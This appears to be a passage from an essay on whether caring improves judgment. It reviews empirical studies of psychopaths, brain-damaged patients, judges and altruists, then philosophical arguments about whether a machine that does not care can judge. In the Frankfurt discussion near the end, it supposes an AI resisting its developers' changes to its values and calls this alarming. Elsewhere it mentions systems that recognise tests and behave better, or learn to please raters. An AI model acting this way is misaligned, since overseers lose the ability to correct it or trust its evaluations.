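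*The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* reports that later studies found a similar failure in boys with callous and unemotional traits. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl then changed the test in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They had prisoners sort a list of acts into the two kinds, so that prisoners could no longer make themselves look good by calling everything wrong. Among 109 prisoners, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The new format also made the test easier to pass without sharing other people's moral views, because a prisoner could sort the list the way he thought they would.

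Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser stated their conclusion in the title of a 2010 paper, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. They gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups' judgments followed the same pattern. They thought it less acceptable to harm someone by direct physical contact than at a distance, even when either kind of harm would save lives. But 14 people are too few to establish that psychopaths know right from wrong, because a comparison that small could easily miss a difference between groups unless it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The dilemmas also did not measure motivation, so they cannot show that psychopaths don't care.

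For *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, researchers gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially a lack of feeling, were more likely to say they would harm one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The students were describing imaginary choices, but the result fits the idea that a lack of concern affects what people do more than what they think is right.

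Psychopathic people's moral judgments also seem to differ slightly from other people's. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. A correlation of 0.16 means psychopathy scores explain less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers. *Rational, emotional, or both?* takes these results to mean that psychopathic people may differ only subtly from others in moral judgment.

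It is also unclear whether the unusual answers are mistakes. Most of these studies count people as unusual if they would kill one person to save five, which many philosophers would also do. Someone might approve of the killing because he cares about the five or because killing the one does not bother him. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a method that separates these possibilities by varying whether an action does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. People with more psychopathic traits consistently gave less weight to the rules. In several studies they also gave less weight to consequences, though some Chinese, American and British samples did not show this. So they do not seem to approve of the killing out of unusual concern for the five. This gives some support to the claim that concern helps people weigh harms, but psychopaths differ from other people in many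 ways besides lacking concern.

The most specific evidence is about fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* compares moral judgments about saying things that upset or frighten people with judgments about injuring them. Psychopathy was more closely related to the judgments about causing fear. This link was statistically mediated by how participants thought the frightening statements would make them feel. People who would not be frightened by a threat apparently see less wrong in making one. The data are correlational, but we should expect this pattern if feeling helps people notice and weigh a harm. A physician with the same insensitivity to fear might treat B's pain correctly without realizing that B was terrified of being put to sleep.

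### Brain damage in adulthood and in infancy

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. The damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that seems to connect thoughts about possible outcomes with feelings about them. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning. He could list many sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation, but then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. In his own life he had lost his job, his savings and his marriage.

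In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues compared the moral judgments of six people who had damage to this area on both sides of the brain with those of 12 people who had damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. On most questions the six patients answered like everyone else. They agreed, for example, that a parent should not abandon a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it. But they were considerably more likely than either comparison group to approve of a repugnant act that would save more lives, such as smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding.

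Rawls objected that a spectator who felt everyone's pleasures and pains would add them up and sacrifice the few to the many. People with blunted emotions gave much the same answer in these studies. So if a physician were willing to sacrifice one patient to save five, a hospital could not tell from this whether she felt a great deal for all six or very little for any of them.

In 2010, Young and several of the same colleagues reported a difference that is harder to defend. Nine patients with this kind of damage judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more permissible than other people did. The patients presumably understood that the would-be murderer wanted his victim dead, but gave the intention less weight because nobody had been hurt.

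All of these patients had grown up with healthy brains. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both had stable, educated families, yet they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared early and late injuries more systematically. They found that patients injured in childhood were more likely than healthy people to approve of breaking rules or hurting others for their own benefit, while patients injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

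The most natural explanation is that people injured as adults were using what they had learned when they could still feel concern. If so, their normal verdicts do not show that moral judgment does not require concern, because they may have needed concern to learn to make those verdicts. The evidence for this is thin because few people suffer such injuries in infancy. The injuries also make it harder to plan and to learn from punishment, so a lack of concern may not be what kept those injured in infancy from learning to make normal moral judgments.

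A similar problem affects the studies of psychopaths. Even a man who has never felt anything for anyone grew up among people who cared when others were hurt. They told him that hitting is wrong and got upset or angry when he did it. When he says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, he may be reporting their reaction rather than his own. To find out whether he can make moral judgments himself, researchers would have to ask him about cases he hasn't been taught.

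Little's argument implies that people without concern will go wrong in such unfamiliar cases. But the moral questions in these experiments were mostly either familiar with agreed answers, such as whether hair-pulling is wrong, or unfamiliar with no agreed answer, such as whether to smother the baby. A better test would use unfamiliar cases with answers that researchers could check. For instance, they could ask people to estimate how distressing a new medical procedure is and compare the estimates with what patients say afterwards.

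### Appeal judges with daughters

Judges who care about an issue usually differ from other judges in many ways, including their politics. Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, avoided this problem by studying judges' children. Parents can choose how many children to have but seldom their sex, so among judges with the same number of children, having a daughter is close to random.

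Glynn and Sen collected 990 cases about women's rights that the US Courts of Appeals decided between 1996 and 2002, most of them about discrimination at work. They gathered information on the families of 224 judges, leaving out adopted children and stepchildren because parents may choose the sex of those. They counted a vote as feminist if it at least partly favoured the woman who was suing or the side representing women's interests.

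Judges with at least one daughter cast feminist votes about 7 percentage points more often than judges who had the same number of children but only sons. Additional daughters made no clear difference. The legal news site Above the Law reported a gap of 16 points among judges with an only child. Those with a daughter cast feminist votes a little over 43 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those with a son, but this comparison includes only 12 judges with a daughter and nine with a son.

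Glynn and Sen considered several explanations. They doubted that judges were trying to protect their daughters, because judges with daughters were not tougher on defendants in criminal cases, even rape cases. They also doubted that daughters lobbied their fathers, because two daughters had no more influence than one. The two main explanations left were that judges learn from their daughters what young women face at work, and that judges come to have an interest in women's success, since an unemployed daughter may need money.

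The first explanation is that concern helps a judge notice harms he had overlooked. Konow made the related point that stakeholders may know things outsiders do not. The second explanation is that the judge has something like a stake in the outcome, although his daughter is not a party to the case. Glynn and Sen leaned towards the first explanation because the effect was clear among men, who had more to learn, but not among women. But that comparison included only 26 women. The estimated effect was 5 points for women and 8 for men, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is too little evidence to choose between the explanations.

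Even if we knew that judges had learned something from their daughters, we would not know whether it improved their judgment. Suppose a judge with a daughter grasps 50% of what a woman loses when a court wrongly rejects her claim, and 70% of what an employer loses when a court wrongly upholds one. If he learns enough from his daughter to raise the 50% to 70%, he becomes even-handed. If he had started at 50% for both, the same lesson would make him favour women. Glynn and Sen recorded which side each judge voted for, but no one had assessed whether the votes were right.

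A future study could separate insight from partiality by sorting cases according to the strength of the claim. Judges who understood discrimination better should vote more often for women with strong claims but no more often for women with weak ones. Judges who simply favoured women would probably vote more often for both groups.

Glynn and Sen's result may also be less secure than it looks. Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, measured how strongly the language of judges' opinions linked men with careers and women with families. Judges with a daughter scored 0.49 standard deviations lower on this measure than comparable judges without one. This seems to support Glynn and Sen, but the finding used their data on judges' families, covered only 98 judges and was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Ash and colleagues also found that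 judges who scored one standard deviation lower voted for women's rights about 4 points more often. Together, the two figures would account for only about 2 of the 7 points that Glynn and Sen reported.

The idea for the study came from research on the US House of Representatives, where Ebonya Washington reported in 2008 that members with more daughters voted more liberally on women's issues between 1997 and 2004. In *Revisiting a Natural Experiment* (2023), Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues extended her work to 20 congresses, starting in 1981. In the four that Washington had studied, each additional daughter raised a member's score for supporting women's issues by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 20, the increase was 0.019, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The members Washington studied showed the effect throughout their careers, but other members did not.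 Green and colleagues concluded that her result was probably due to chance, and suspected that natural experiments are more likely to be published when their results are striking.

Having daughters might influence judges more than politicians, because judges hear evidence in individual cases and do not have to please voters or party leaders. But Glynn and Sen's cases came from almost the same years as the votes in Washington's study, and nobody seems to have repeated their analysis with a new set of judges. The study is cleverly designed, but for now its result is only weak evidence that a personal tie helps a judge notice more.

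### Large rewards for being right

A judge who does not care about the parties might still work hard if she gained something by being right. Students in the Texas accident experiments were biased even though they earned a dollar for guessing the award accurately, but perhaps a dollar was too little. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi reasoning problems, first for no bonus and then, with different problems, for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical student's monthly income.

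One of the problems is about breast cancer screening. Of women screened at age 40, 1 per cent have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer? In a group of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer would test positive, and so would about 95 of the 990 without it. The answer is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 8 per cent. Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is.

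Students who could win the large bonus spent about 40 per cent longer on each question than those offered the small one. They got 48 per cent of the trick questions that tempt people into a hasty answer right, compared with 38 per cent for the small-bonus group. They did no better, to a statistically significant degree, on the other kinds of problem. When the researchers stated problems like the one about breast cancer in percentages, students got 11 per cent right with the small bonus and about 8 per cent with the large one. Economists and students who forecast the results expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

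Enke and colleagues suggest that people often lack the right way of looking at a problem, and that trying harder does not give it to them. This weakens the claim that concern improves judgment through effort, since a caring physician who has never learned to interpret test results would probably make the same mistake even if she took longer. But the students could only think harder about the questions on the screen, whereas a physician who makes an effort can also find out more about her patients. The experiment shows little benefit from thinking longer about the same facts, but it did not measure how much people gain by looking for new ones.

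### Organ donors and effective altruists

Batson's students became less fair when they imagined one sick child's feelings. If empathy generally has this effect, very empathic people should be especially partial, and people who reason carefully should treat strangers more fairly. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. They studied two groups who do far more for strangers than most people do. These were 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, usually a kidney, and 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out where help does the most good. The researchers compared both groups with 176 people from the general population.

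Effective altruists did better than the general population on several reasoning tests, but were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. Organ donors reported more concern for others and fewer psychopathic traits. They did worse than the general population on trick questions like those in the Nairobi experiment, but better on a harder set of reasoning problems.

Despite these differences, both groups were unusually impartial. They had a higher opinion than other people did of someone who helped distant strangers when that did more good than helping a person close by. They also gave up more money for others in a task that varied how close the other person was, and the organ donors gave up the most. Both groups chose the more effective of two charities more often, although the organ donors, when asked directly, rated effectiveness as less important than the general population did.

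Within each of the three groups, people with more empathy were more likely to say that strangers deserve help as much as people close to them. Better reasoning often correlated with choosing effective charities, but among effective altruists it also correlated with donating a smaller share of income. In the general population, people who reasoned well cared more about effectiveness only if they also had high empathy.

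These results conflict with Batson's less than they seem to. His students felt for one child, chosen by the researchers, while the organ donors appear to feel for people in general. The donors resemble the physician in the small model who is equally concerned for both patients. But the study cannot show that empathy made anyone impartial, because it measured people only once, and giving a kidney to a stranger might itself change how someone thinks about strangers. The donor sample was small, and the researchers ran many comparisons, some exploratory. They also decided in advance that helping a distant stranger more effectively was the better choice, which someone with a sick brother might reasonably dispute.

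The study best supports the idea that concern improves judgment by helping people weigh others' interests, since people with more empathy gave strangers' interests more weight. It also fits the idea that concern moves people to make an effort, because in the general population those with more empathy gave more of their income to charity. It doesn't support the idea that concern helps people notice what others feel. The organ donors were no better than the general population at identifying emotions in written statements, and the effective altruists were worse at it but still gave away more of their income than any other group.

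## The argument over whether a machine that does not care can judge, 1979 to 2026

A psychopath who feels nothing for other people still cares what happens to himself, but a computer may not care about anything. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a machine could judge. Some of their objections concern its reliability, and others concern its standing to judge. A third group concerns *answerability*, which means the losing side can call on someone to defend the verdict and blame that person if it was wrong. A hospital can give a formula standing by adopting it, but this doesn't make it useful to blame the formula for a wrong verdict.

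### Computers that don't give a damn

In a 1979 essay on language, the American philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he thought some stories make sense only to a reader with a self that can suffer embarrassment, guilt or loss. In one of his examples, a dog frightened a friend's pet rat, which ran up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" let the jeans down to free it, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. Haugeland thought a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was.

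Another of Haugeland's examples, from Aesop, is closer to a judge's work. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake takes revenge on his animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and proposes that they be friends again, since they are now even. The snake refuses because the farmer can never forget his son and it can never forget its tail. A judge who only counted injuries might think the farmer's offer fair. Haugeland argued that we understand the refusal because we too have things whose loss we would not get over.

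This claim has not held up for translation. Language models now pick a suitable German word for "sheepishly" and can explain why the snake refused. Haugeland's defenders can reply that producing the right answer is not the same as understanding it. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his essay to language models and argues that understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. That may be correct, but we can no longer use it to predict which mistakes a system without understanding will make.

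### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed a similar idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Smith called what computers do *reckoning*, or skilled calculation, and contrasted it with *judgment*, which he defined as dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, but he also thought a judge must care about the world. In his view, a system has to distinguish right from wrong, and the difference has to matter to it.

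Cantwell Smith therefore wanted a judge with a stake in being right but none in the outcome, which is close to what Adam Smith wanted. A's sister fails Cantwell Smith's test because she wants one answer too much, and a computer fails it because it does not care which answer it gives.

He expected reckoning to change the world as much as the Scientific Revolution did, so AI's later successes in mathematics and coding do not refute him. Mitchell counts such successes as reckoning and thinks nobody has yet begun to build judgment. But if every new success is classified as reckoning after the fact, the distinction will not help a hospital decide which tasks to give a machine.

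A more useful version of the argument would predict where machines go wrong. Mitchell borrows an image from a children's book in which a Muppet tours a museum of everything in the world and finds a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside. B's wince belongs in that category because nobody wrote it on his chart. Software that ranked patients by their charts would miss it, but so would a physician who read only the charts, and software that questioned the nurses might catch it. Some apparent failures of judgment therefore come from a lack of access to information.

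Cantwell Smith also feared that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect nothing more from one another. A hospital with good ranking software might stop asking its physicians to look at patients for themselves, whether or not the software could judge.

### A life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objected to machines on different grounds. He imagined Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. Intensive treatment would probably give Zack another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it he will die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. It accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give, and Adam follows it and sleeps well.

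Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. Nobody would criticise Adam for using an app to calculate a mortgage, or for taking a mechanic's word about a noisy engine, because any competent person could solve those problems for him. But the decision about Zack belongs to Adam. If he later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, and having followed the best advice available will not help.

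Sparrow also argues that the app is a poor adviser. Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, he says that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it. Someone who has faced a similar choice about her own father may have something to say to Adam, even if the same words would be empty coming from a glib speaker. A sentiment that is profound coming from an admirable person can be banal on a tea towel. Machines cannot "stand behind" their words, in Gaita's phrase, because they have no life that could show they understand what is at stake. They also lack the faces and voices we use to tell sincere people from glib ones. Sparrow concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and can advise us only as a book can.

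Much of what is wrong with Adam's behaviour has nothing to do with machines, since he would have been just as shallow if he had handed the decision to a panel of human experts. The argument about moral authority applies specifically to machines, but it fits a friend's advice better than a ruling between strangers. B's family will probably know nothing about the triage officer's life, and her authority comes from the hospital that appointed her.

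Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changed the story to produce a different reaction. In this version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. Hal knows Adam better than anyone else does, so Adam asks it what he should do, given his own values and his father's. He still accepts that the decision is his. Gogoshin thinks few people would criticise Adam, and adds that even the message on a tea towel can be worth taking seriously.

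Hal does seem a better adviser than the app, but only for someone making a decision about his own life. If A's sister had a Hal that knew her equally well, it would predict that she would give her brother the bed. Gogoshin accepts that a good adviser should also raise considerations the person has missed, and that Hal may have no values of its own to draw on for this.

Gogoshin's other reply is that most moral failures come from selfishness, impulsiveness, inattention or weakness of will, and only some from ignorance. A machine that reliably followed its own good advice would therefore avoid many of them. But concern often motivates people to do the right thing, as the studies of psychopaths suggested, and a machine without it would need some other motive.

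### Zombies and testimony

Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes a moral zombie that would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise as people do, but would never feel pleasure, pain or guilt. She argues that it would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are not moral agents either, because they also feel nothing.

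Véliz gives the example of a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The person's aching arms are no reason for the robot to help, because it has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. It is only following an instruction. Véliz thinks a judge must have felt some pain, but not every kind. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because she has felt pain of some sort. In Véliz's view, "entities that do not feel cannot value", and so cannot act for moral reasons.

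A zombie that behaved exactly like a good physician would, by definition, rank patients as accurately as the physician, so the thought experiment cannot show that lacking feeling leads to mistakes. Véliz argues separately that lacking feeling does lead to mistakes, because programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. If they tell it not to make people cry, it will refuse to vaccinate children, and if they add an exception for vaccines, it will get another case wrong.

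This is a good objection to hand-written rules, but it is weaker against language models, which learn from enormous numbers of examples and handle cases like vaccines correctly. They can still learn the wrong thing, such as what pleases the people who rate their answers, so the general worry about proxies remains.

Véliz also worries that if people start blaming algorithms, the people who designed, bought and supervised them will escape responsibility and become more careless. Punishing the machine instead would achieve nothing, since locking up a robot that values nothing would only be for show. This is a strong reason to keep a human answerable for a machine's decisions, even when those decisions are good.

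Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extended the argument from what machines do to what they tell us. They relied on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that making a claim is a kind of action. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it with reasons.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
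3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its output.
4. So a machine asserts nothing, and its output alone gives nobody a reason to believe anything.
5. So unless a human being vouches for the output, it is worthless as evidence.

Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. But the parrot does not know that red things are coloured or that they are not green, and it cannot justify what it says. He also imagines a two-year-old who cheerfully announces that the house is on fire. She does not mean it, because she has no intention of grabbing her favourite toy and running.

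The fourth step is the weakest. If the parrot is right 99 times in 100, its squawk is good evidence for anyone who knows its record. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that the listener is then relying on her own judgment about the parrot, and is responsible for that judgment. That seems fair, but her responsibility for trusting the parrot doesn't make it any less accurate. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person of sound judgment who has watched a machine for long enough may vouch for it even if she can't explain how it works.

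The testimony gap matters most after the decision. Suppose ranking software puts B first and A's family ask why. "The machine said so" might excuse the physician, but it does not justify the ranking, which somebody has to be ready to defend. The hospital could appoint a physician to do this, but if she cannot check the ranking, she will take the blame for it anyway. Sparrow and Flenady think the same problem arises when software only lists military targets and soldiers attack them as a matter of routine.

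| Argument | What the machine supposedly lacks | What it concerns | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugeland | A self that can suffer embarrassment, guilt or loss | Reliability | Accurate readings of cases that turn on such feelings |
| Cantwell Smith | A commitment to getting the world right | Reliability | Good verdicts when the file leaves something out |
| Sparrow | A life that backs its words | Standing | Judges whose authority comes from their appointment |
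| Véliz, on proxies | A grasp of what the rules are for | Reliability | Sound handling of exceptions nobody listed |
| Véliz, on blame | The capacity to suffer a penalty | Answerability | A person who accepts the blame |
| Sparrow and Flenady | Responsibility for what it tells us | Answerability | A person able to check and vouch for it |

Better machines could weaken the arguments about reliability, but would leave the others largely unchanged. This may be why the dispute has continued despite so many improvements in AI.

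### An adviser modelled on the ideal observer

If Roderick Firth was right that a judge with enough knowledge and no particular interests does not need compassion, a machine might come closer to his ideal observer than any human could. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would gather the relevant facts, apply the user's own moral principles and suggest what to do. Like Firth's observer, it would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it could give two people different advice about the same act because it would start from their different values.

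Most of Firth's other requirements are harder for a machine to meet. No machine is omniscient, though one can read far more than a physician has time for. Firth also required the observer to be an otherwise normal human being, which a machine is not. A system without experiences presumably cannot picture other people's experiences as vividly as he required. But if vividness is only a way of getting people to give a harm its full weight, a machine that gave the harm full weight by other means would not need vividness.

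The user's values are a more practical problem. If A's sister believes that family comes first, the adviser will help her act on that belief consistently and with excellent information. It will have no stake of its own in the outcome, but its advice will reflect hers. A hospital that used such a system for triage would have to choose the values itself, as it already does when it writes a policy.

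*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives the fullest reply to Véliz. It argues that an entity with no experiences could act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong. The entity would not know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain changes their behaviour, and that causing it is bad. On this account, that is enough for it to know its obligations. People often rely on the same kind of knowledge. For example, we can understand why it might be wrong to hurt an octopus even though nobody can imagine what it is like to be one.

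Véliz would say that we manage this because we have felt some pain ourselves. Semler doubts that a little experience is enough. Mel, who has only ever been ordinarily sad, does not understand depression as a result, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she said she did. The example shows that slight experience is not enough, but some experience may still be necessary. Semler accepts that the case is partly speculative, because no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness.

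Language models are trained on what people have written about their own pain, grief and fear, so they are less isolated from experience than a zombie that had to work everything out alone. But they have the same weakness as the indifferent physician who relied on the nurses. If patients like A have written more about their illnesses than patients like B, a model may identify more of what A stands to lose.

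Semler also makes the useful point that anyone who thinks machines should never sentence criminals has to explain why sentencing in particular requires a conscious judge. Pointing out that machines lack consciousness is not enough.

### Valuing people without feeling

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) go further in *Artificial Persons*, arguing that a system with no feelings could in principle value other people for their own sake. They start from Rawls's view that a person, for political purposes, is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. Rawls wanted citizens to act *from* principles of justice, not merely comply while it suited them.

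Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls's concern was reliability, though his requirement appears to be about people's inner motives, since a citizen who complies only when it suits him will stop when circumstances change. Training could give a machine a disposition to comply that does not change with circumstances. Researchers could also test the machine in ways they cannot test people, for example by putting the same system in the majority in some votes and the minority in others to see whether it applies the same principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a system might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

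They treat concern for others in the same way. Valuing people "does not reduce to having warm feelings toward them", they write, and a stable disposition to give weight to other people's flourishing could serve the same purpose. They do not think any present system has the capacities of a person, and they expect someone would have to build those capacities deliberately.

The more a system can notice that a new case is different, weigh one consideration against another and change its procedure when someone gives it a good reason, the less convincing it is to compare it to a good set of scales, which treats everyone equally without valuing them but can do none of these things. Whether such a system would value people or only behave as if it did is still open, but the difference would be hard to find in its verdicts.

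### Whether training could produce caring

Véliz lists Frankfurt among the philosophers whose views seem to require feeling, because he described free agents as guided by what they really care about. But Frankfurt treated caring as a matter of the will, so on his view a machine's lack of feeling does not settle whether it can care.

The fact that somebody else gave a machine its values does not settle whether it can judge, either. Frankfurt thought an attitude becomes a person's own when she identifies with it, wherever it came from. Gogoshin makes a similar point, that human values also come at least partly from outside. Even Véliz agrees that being programmed is not the problem. She objects that a machine cannot feel the dissatisfaction that might lead someone with a religious upbringing to change the course of her life.

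The AI company Anthropic takes a position close to Frankfurt's in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe the constitution as a document about the model's character, values and aims, much more than a list of permitted and forbidden acts. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it deals with and hopes Claude will treat these values as its own, arguing that everyone's character comes from somewhere. Anthropic also admits that Claude's agreement with the document is not strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it helped produce that agreement.

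That admission concerns the hardest of Frankfurt's conditions for a machine to meet. A person who identifies with a desire takes a position on it. If the same training produces both the desire and the approval of it, the approval may be just another trained response. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks thinks moral judgment involves stepping back from one's own motives and asking whether it would be good to act on them. A system that only maximises a fixed reward cannot do this. A system that learns what people prefer might not do it either, because it could become certain of their preferences without asking whether those preferences are good. Sparks sees no reason to think a better design is impossible.

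Human upbringing raises a milder form of the same problem, since parents teach children what to value and also to approve of those values. But as children grow up, they suffer from some of their own mistakes and meet people who had no part in raising them. An adult's values have therefore usually survived more opposition than a model's.

Frankfurt also thought that someone who cares about a thing acts to keep caring about it. A system might meet this condition in a small way by noticing that it had neglected B's chart and going back to it. It might also resist its developers' attempts to change its values, which would look more like caring but would be alarming in a machine whose values might be wrong. But caring doesn't require resisting correction, since a physician who loves her patients can also want colleagues to correct her.

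Bennett Helm describes caring as a pattern of emotions, which seems to mean that machines cannot care unless a state can count as an emotion without being felt. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite research by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) suggesting that language models have "functional emotions", internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what the models do. If a representation of alarm made a system check a struggling patient again, it would do some of what Helm expects alarm to do, whether or not the system felt anything.

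Trained dispositions could therefore count as caring on Frankfurt's account, though nobody has shown that any do. Even if they did, that should not reassure B much, because on this account it is possible to care about almost anything. A system might care about keeping its users satisfied, which would lead it to favour whichever family was using it.

### The lawyers' arguments in 2026

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in June 2026 that AI should never replace human judges. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he finds AI useful for managing documents in complex fraud cases. But he thinks judging depends partly on impressions and on moral and emotional responses, and that AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". An experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gives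 some support to this argument about reliability. In it, a language model followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, though many lawyers would call that a virtue.

Sumption also predicts that people will less readily accept a decision against them from a machine than from a human. If he is right, machines have a problem of standing that could shrink as people get used to them. But a machine with nothing to gain from either side's victory easily passes Hobbes's test.

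Keith Swisher, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues that AI lacks moral relations and legal ethics, so it cannot make moral judgments or protect the public (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Swisher on the Moral Gaps in Legal Machines*, 2026). Until someone remedies this, he would bar it from replacing judges and lawyers and keep it under close human supervision.

The blog's editor, Lawrence Solum, recommends the paper but thinks it assumes too much. Swisher concedes that machines can satisfy John Stuart Mill's account of blame, which centres on punishment, so his objection works only if blame depends on relationships between people, as P. F. Strawson and T. M. Scanlon believed. Solum also points out that someone who judges a system by its consequences could accept that machines feel no pain and have no moral relations but deny that this disqualifies them. Solum is right that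 Swisher needs a further premise. That premise is easier to supply for answerability than for accuracy, because the losing side can reasonably want a person to reply to their complaint.

Nathalie Smuha, who teaches at Toronto, is less sure that machines and human sympathy are opposed. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), she adopts Nussbaum's ideal of a judge who uses emotion and imagination to see the parties as individuals. Older kinds of AI seem to conflict with that ideal, but Smuha argues that generative AI, which can imitate some human qualities, could either help judges live up to it or make them worse, depending on how courts design and use it. She favours systems that create some "friction".

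Her proposal makes sense if the human judge still imagines each party's situation. A program could describe an eviction to a judge who has always been rich, first from the point of view of a tenant with small children and then from the landlord's. If the judge left the sympathising to the program and merely signed the result, the arrangement would be no better than Adam's app.

Zoe McCallum would rather be judged by a robot, according to the title of her November 2026 article. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarizes her argument that AI knows the law thoroughly, rules consistently throughout the day, and is less biased than human beings. Downes replies that people have a good reason to dislike being judged by a machine. He thinks human judges sense countless differences between cases that they cannot put into words, and that AI systems are "still toys in comparison"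 with the brain. But a judge who cannot explain what she senses might be picking up a real difference between two defendants or only one's accent, and somebody would have to check her decisions to find out which.

Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, had already argued that the dislike of machine decisions is itself a harmful bias. He argues that people harm themselves when they turn down better decisions because a machine made them, for instance by rejecting self-driving cars. He does not claim that robots deserve fair treatment. His argument is persuasive about cars, where passengers mainly want to arrive safely. A defendant wants an accurate verdict, but he may also want to tell somebody his side of the story and get an answer.

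### Half of Smith's spectator

Half of what defines Adam Smith's impartial spectator is having no stake in the matter, and a machine can easily match that. It has nothing of its own to lose, so it has less need of a conscience to restrain it, and without pride it has no reason to defend its old rulings.

The other half, the spectator's sympathy and his wish to deserve approval, is more difficult because it has to be added to the machine, not just left out like a stake in the outcome. Instructions can do some of what sympathy does for a human judge. In the small model, the indifferent judge's only mistake was failing to act, and a hospital could correct that by requiring her to treat someone in every case. But this works only while she notices the same share of each patient's harm. A system that had learned to detect more of A's harm than of B's might put A first, and since the result would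 not trouble it, someone else would have to notice the harm to B that it had missed.

The critics want a judge who can feel remorse, and remorse gives her a stake in being right. But if she feared remorse enough, she might fall into the self-deceit Smith described and avoid finding out that she had been wrong.

A machine with no stake of its own can still be biased by other people's stakes. If an insurer trained the software that ranked patients for a bed, and saved money whenever a cheaper patient got it, the insurer would gain from a ranking that favoured cheaper patients, even though the software would not. The patient also might not see the insurer, whereas the mayor in *Tumey* had to sit in court where the defendant could see him.

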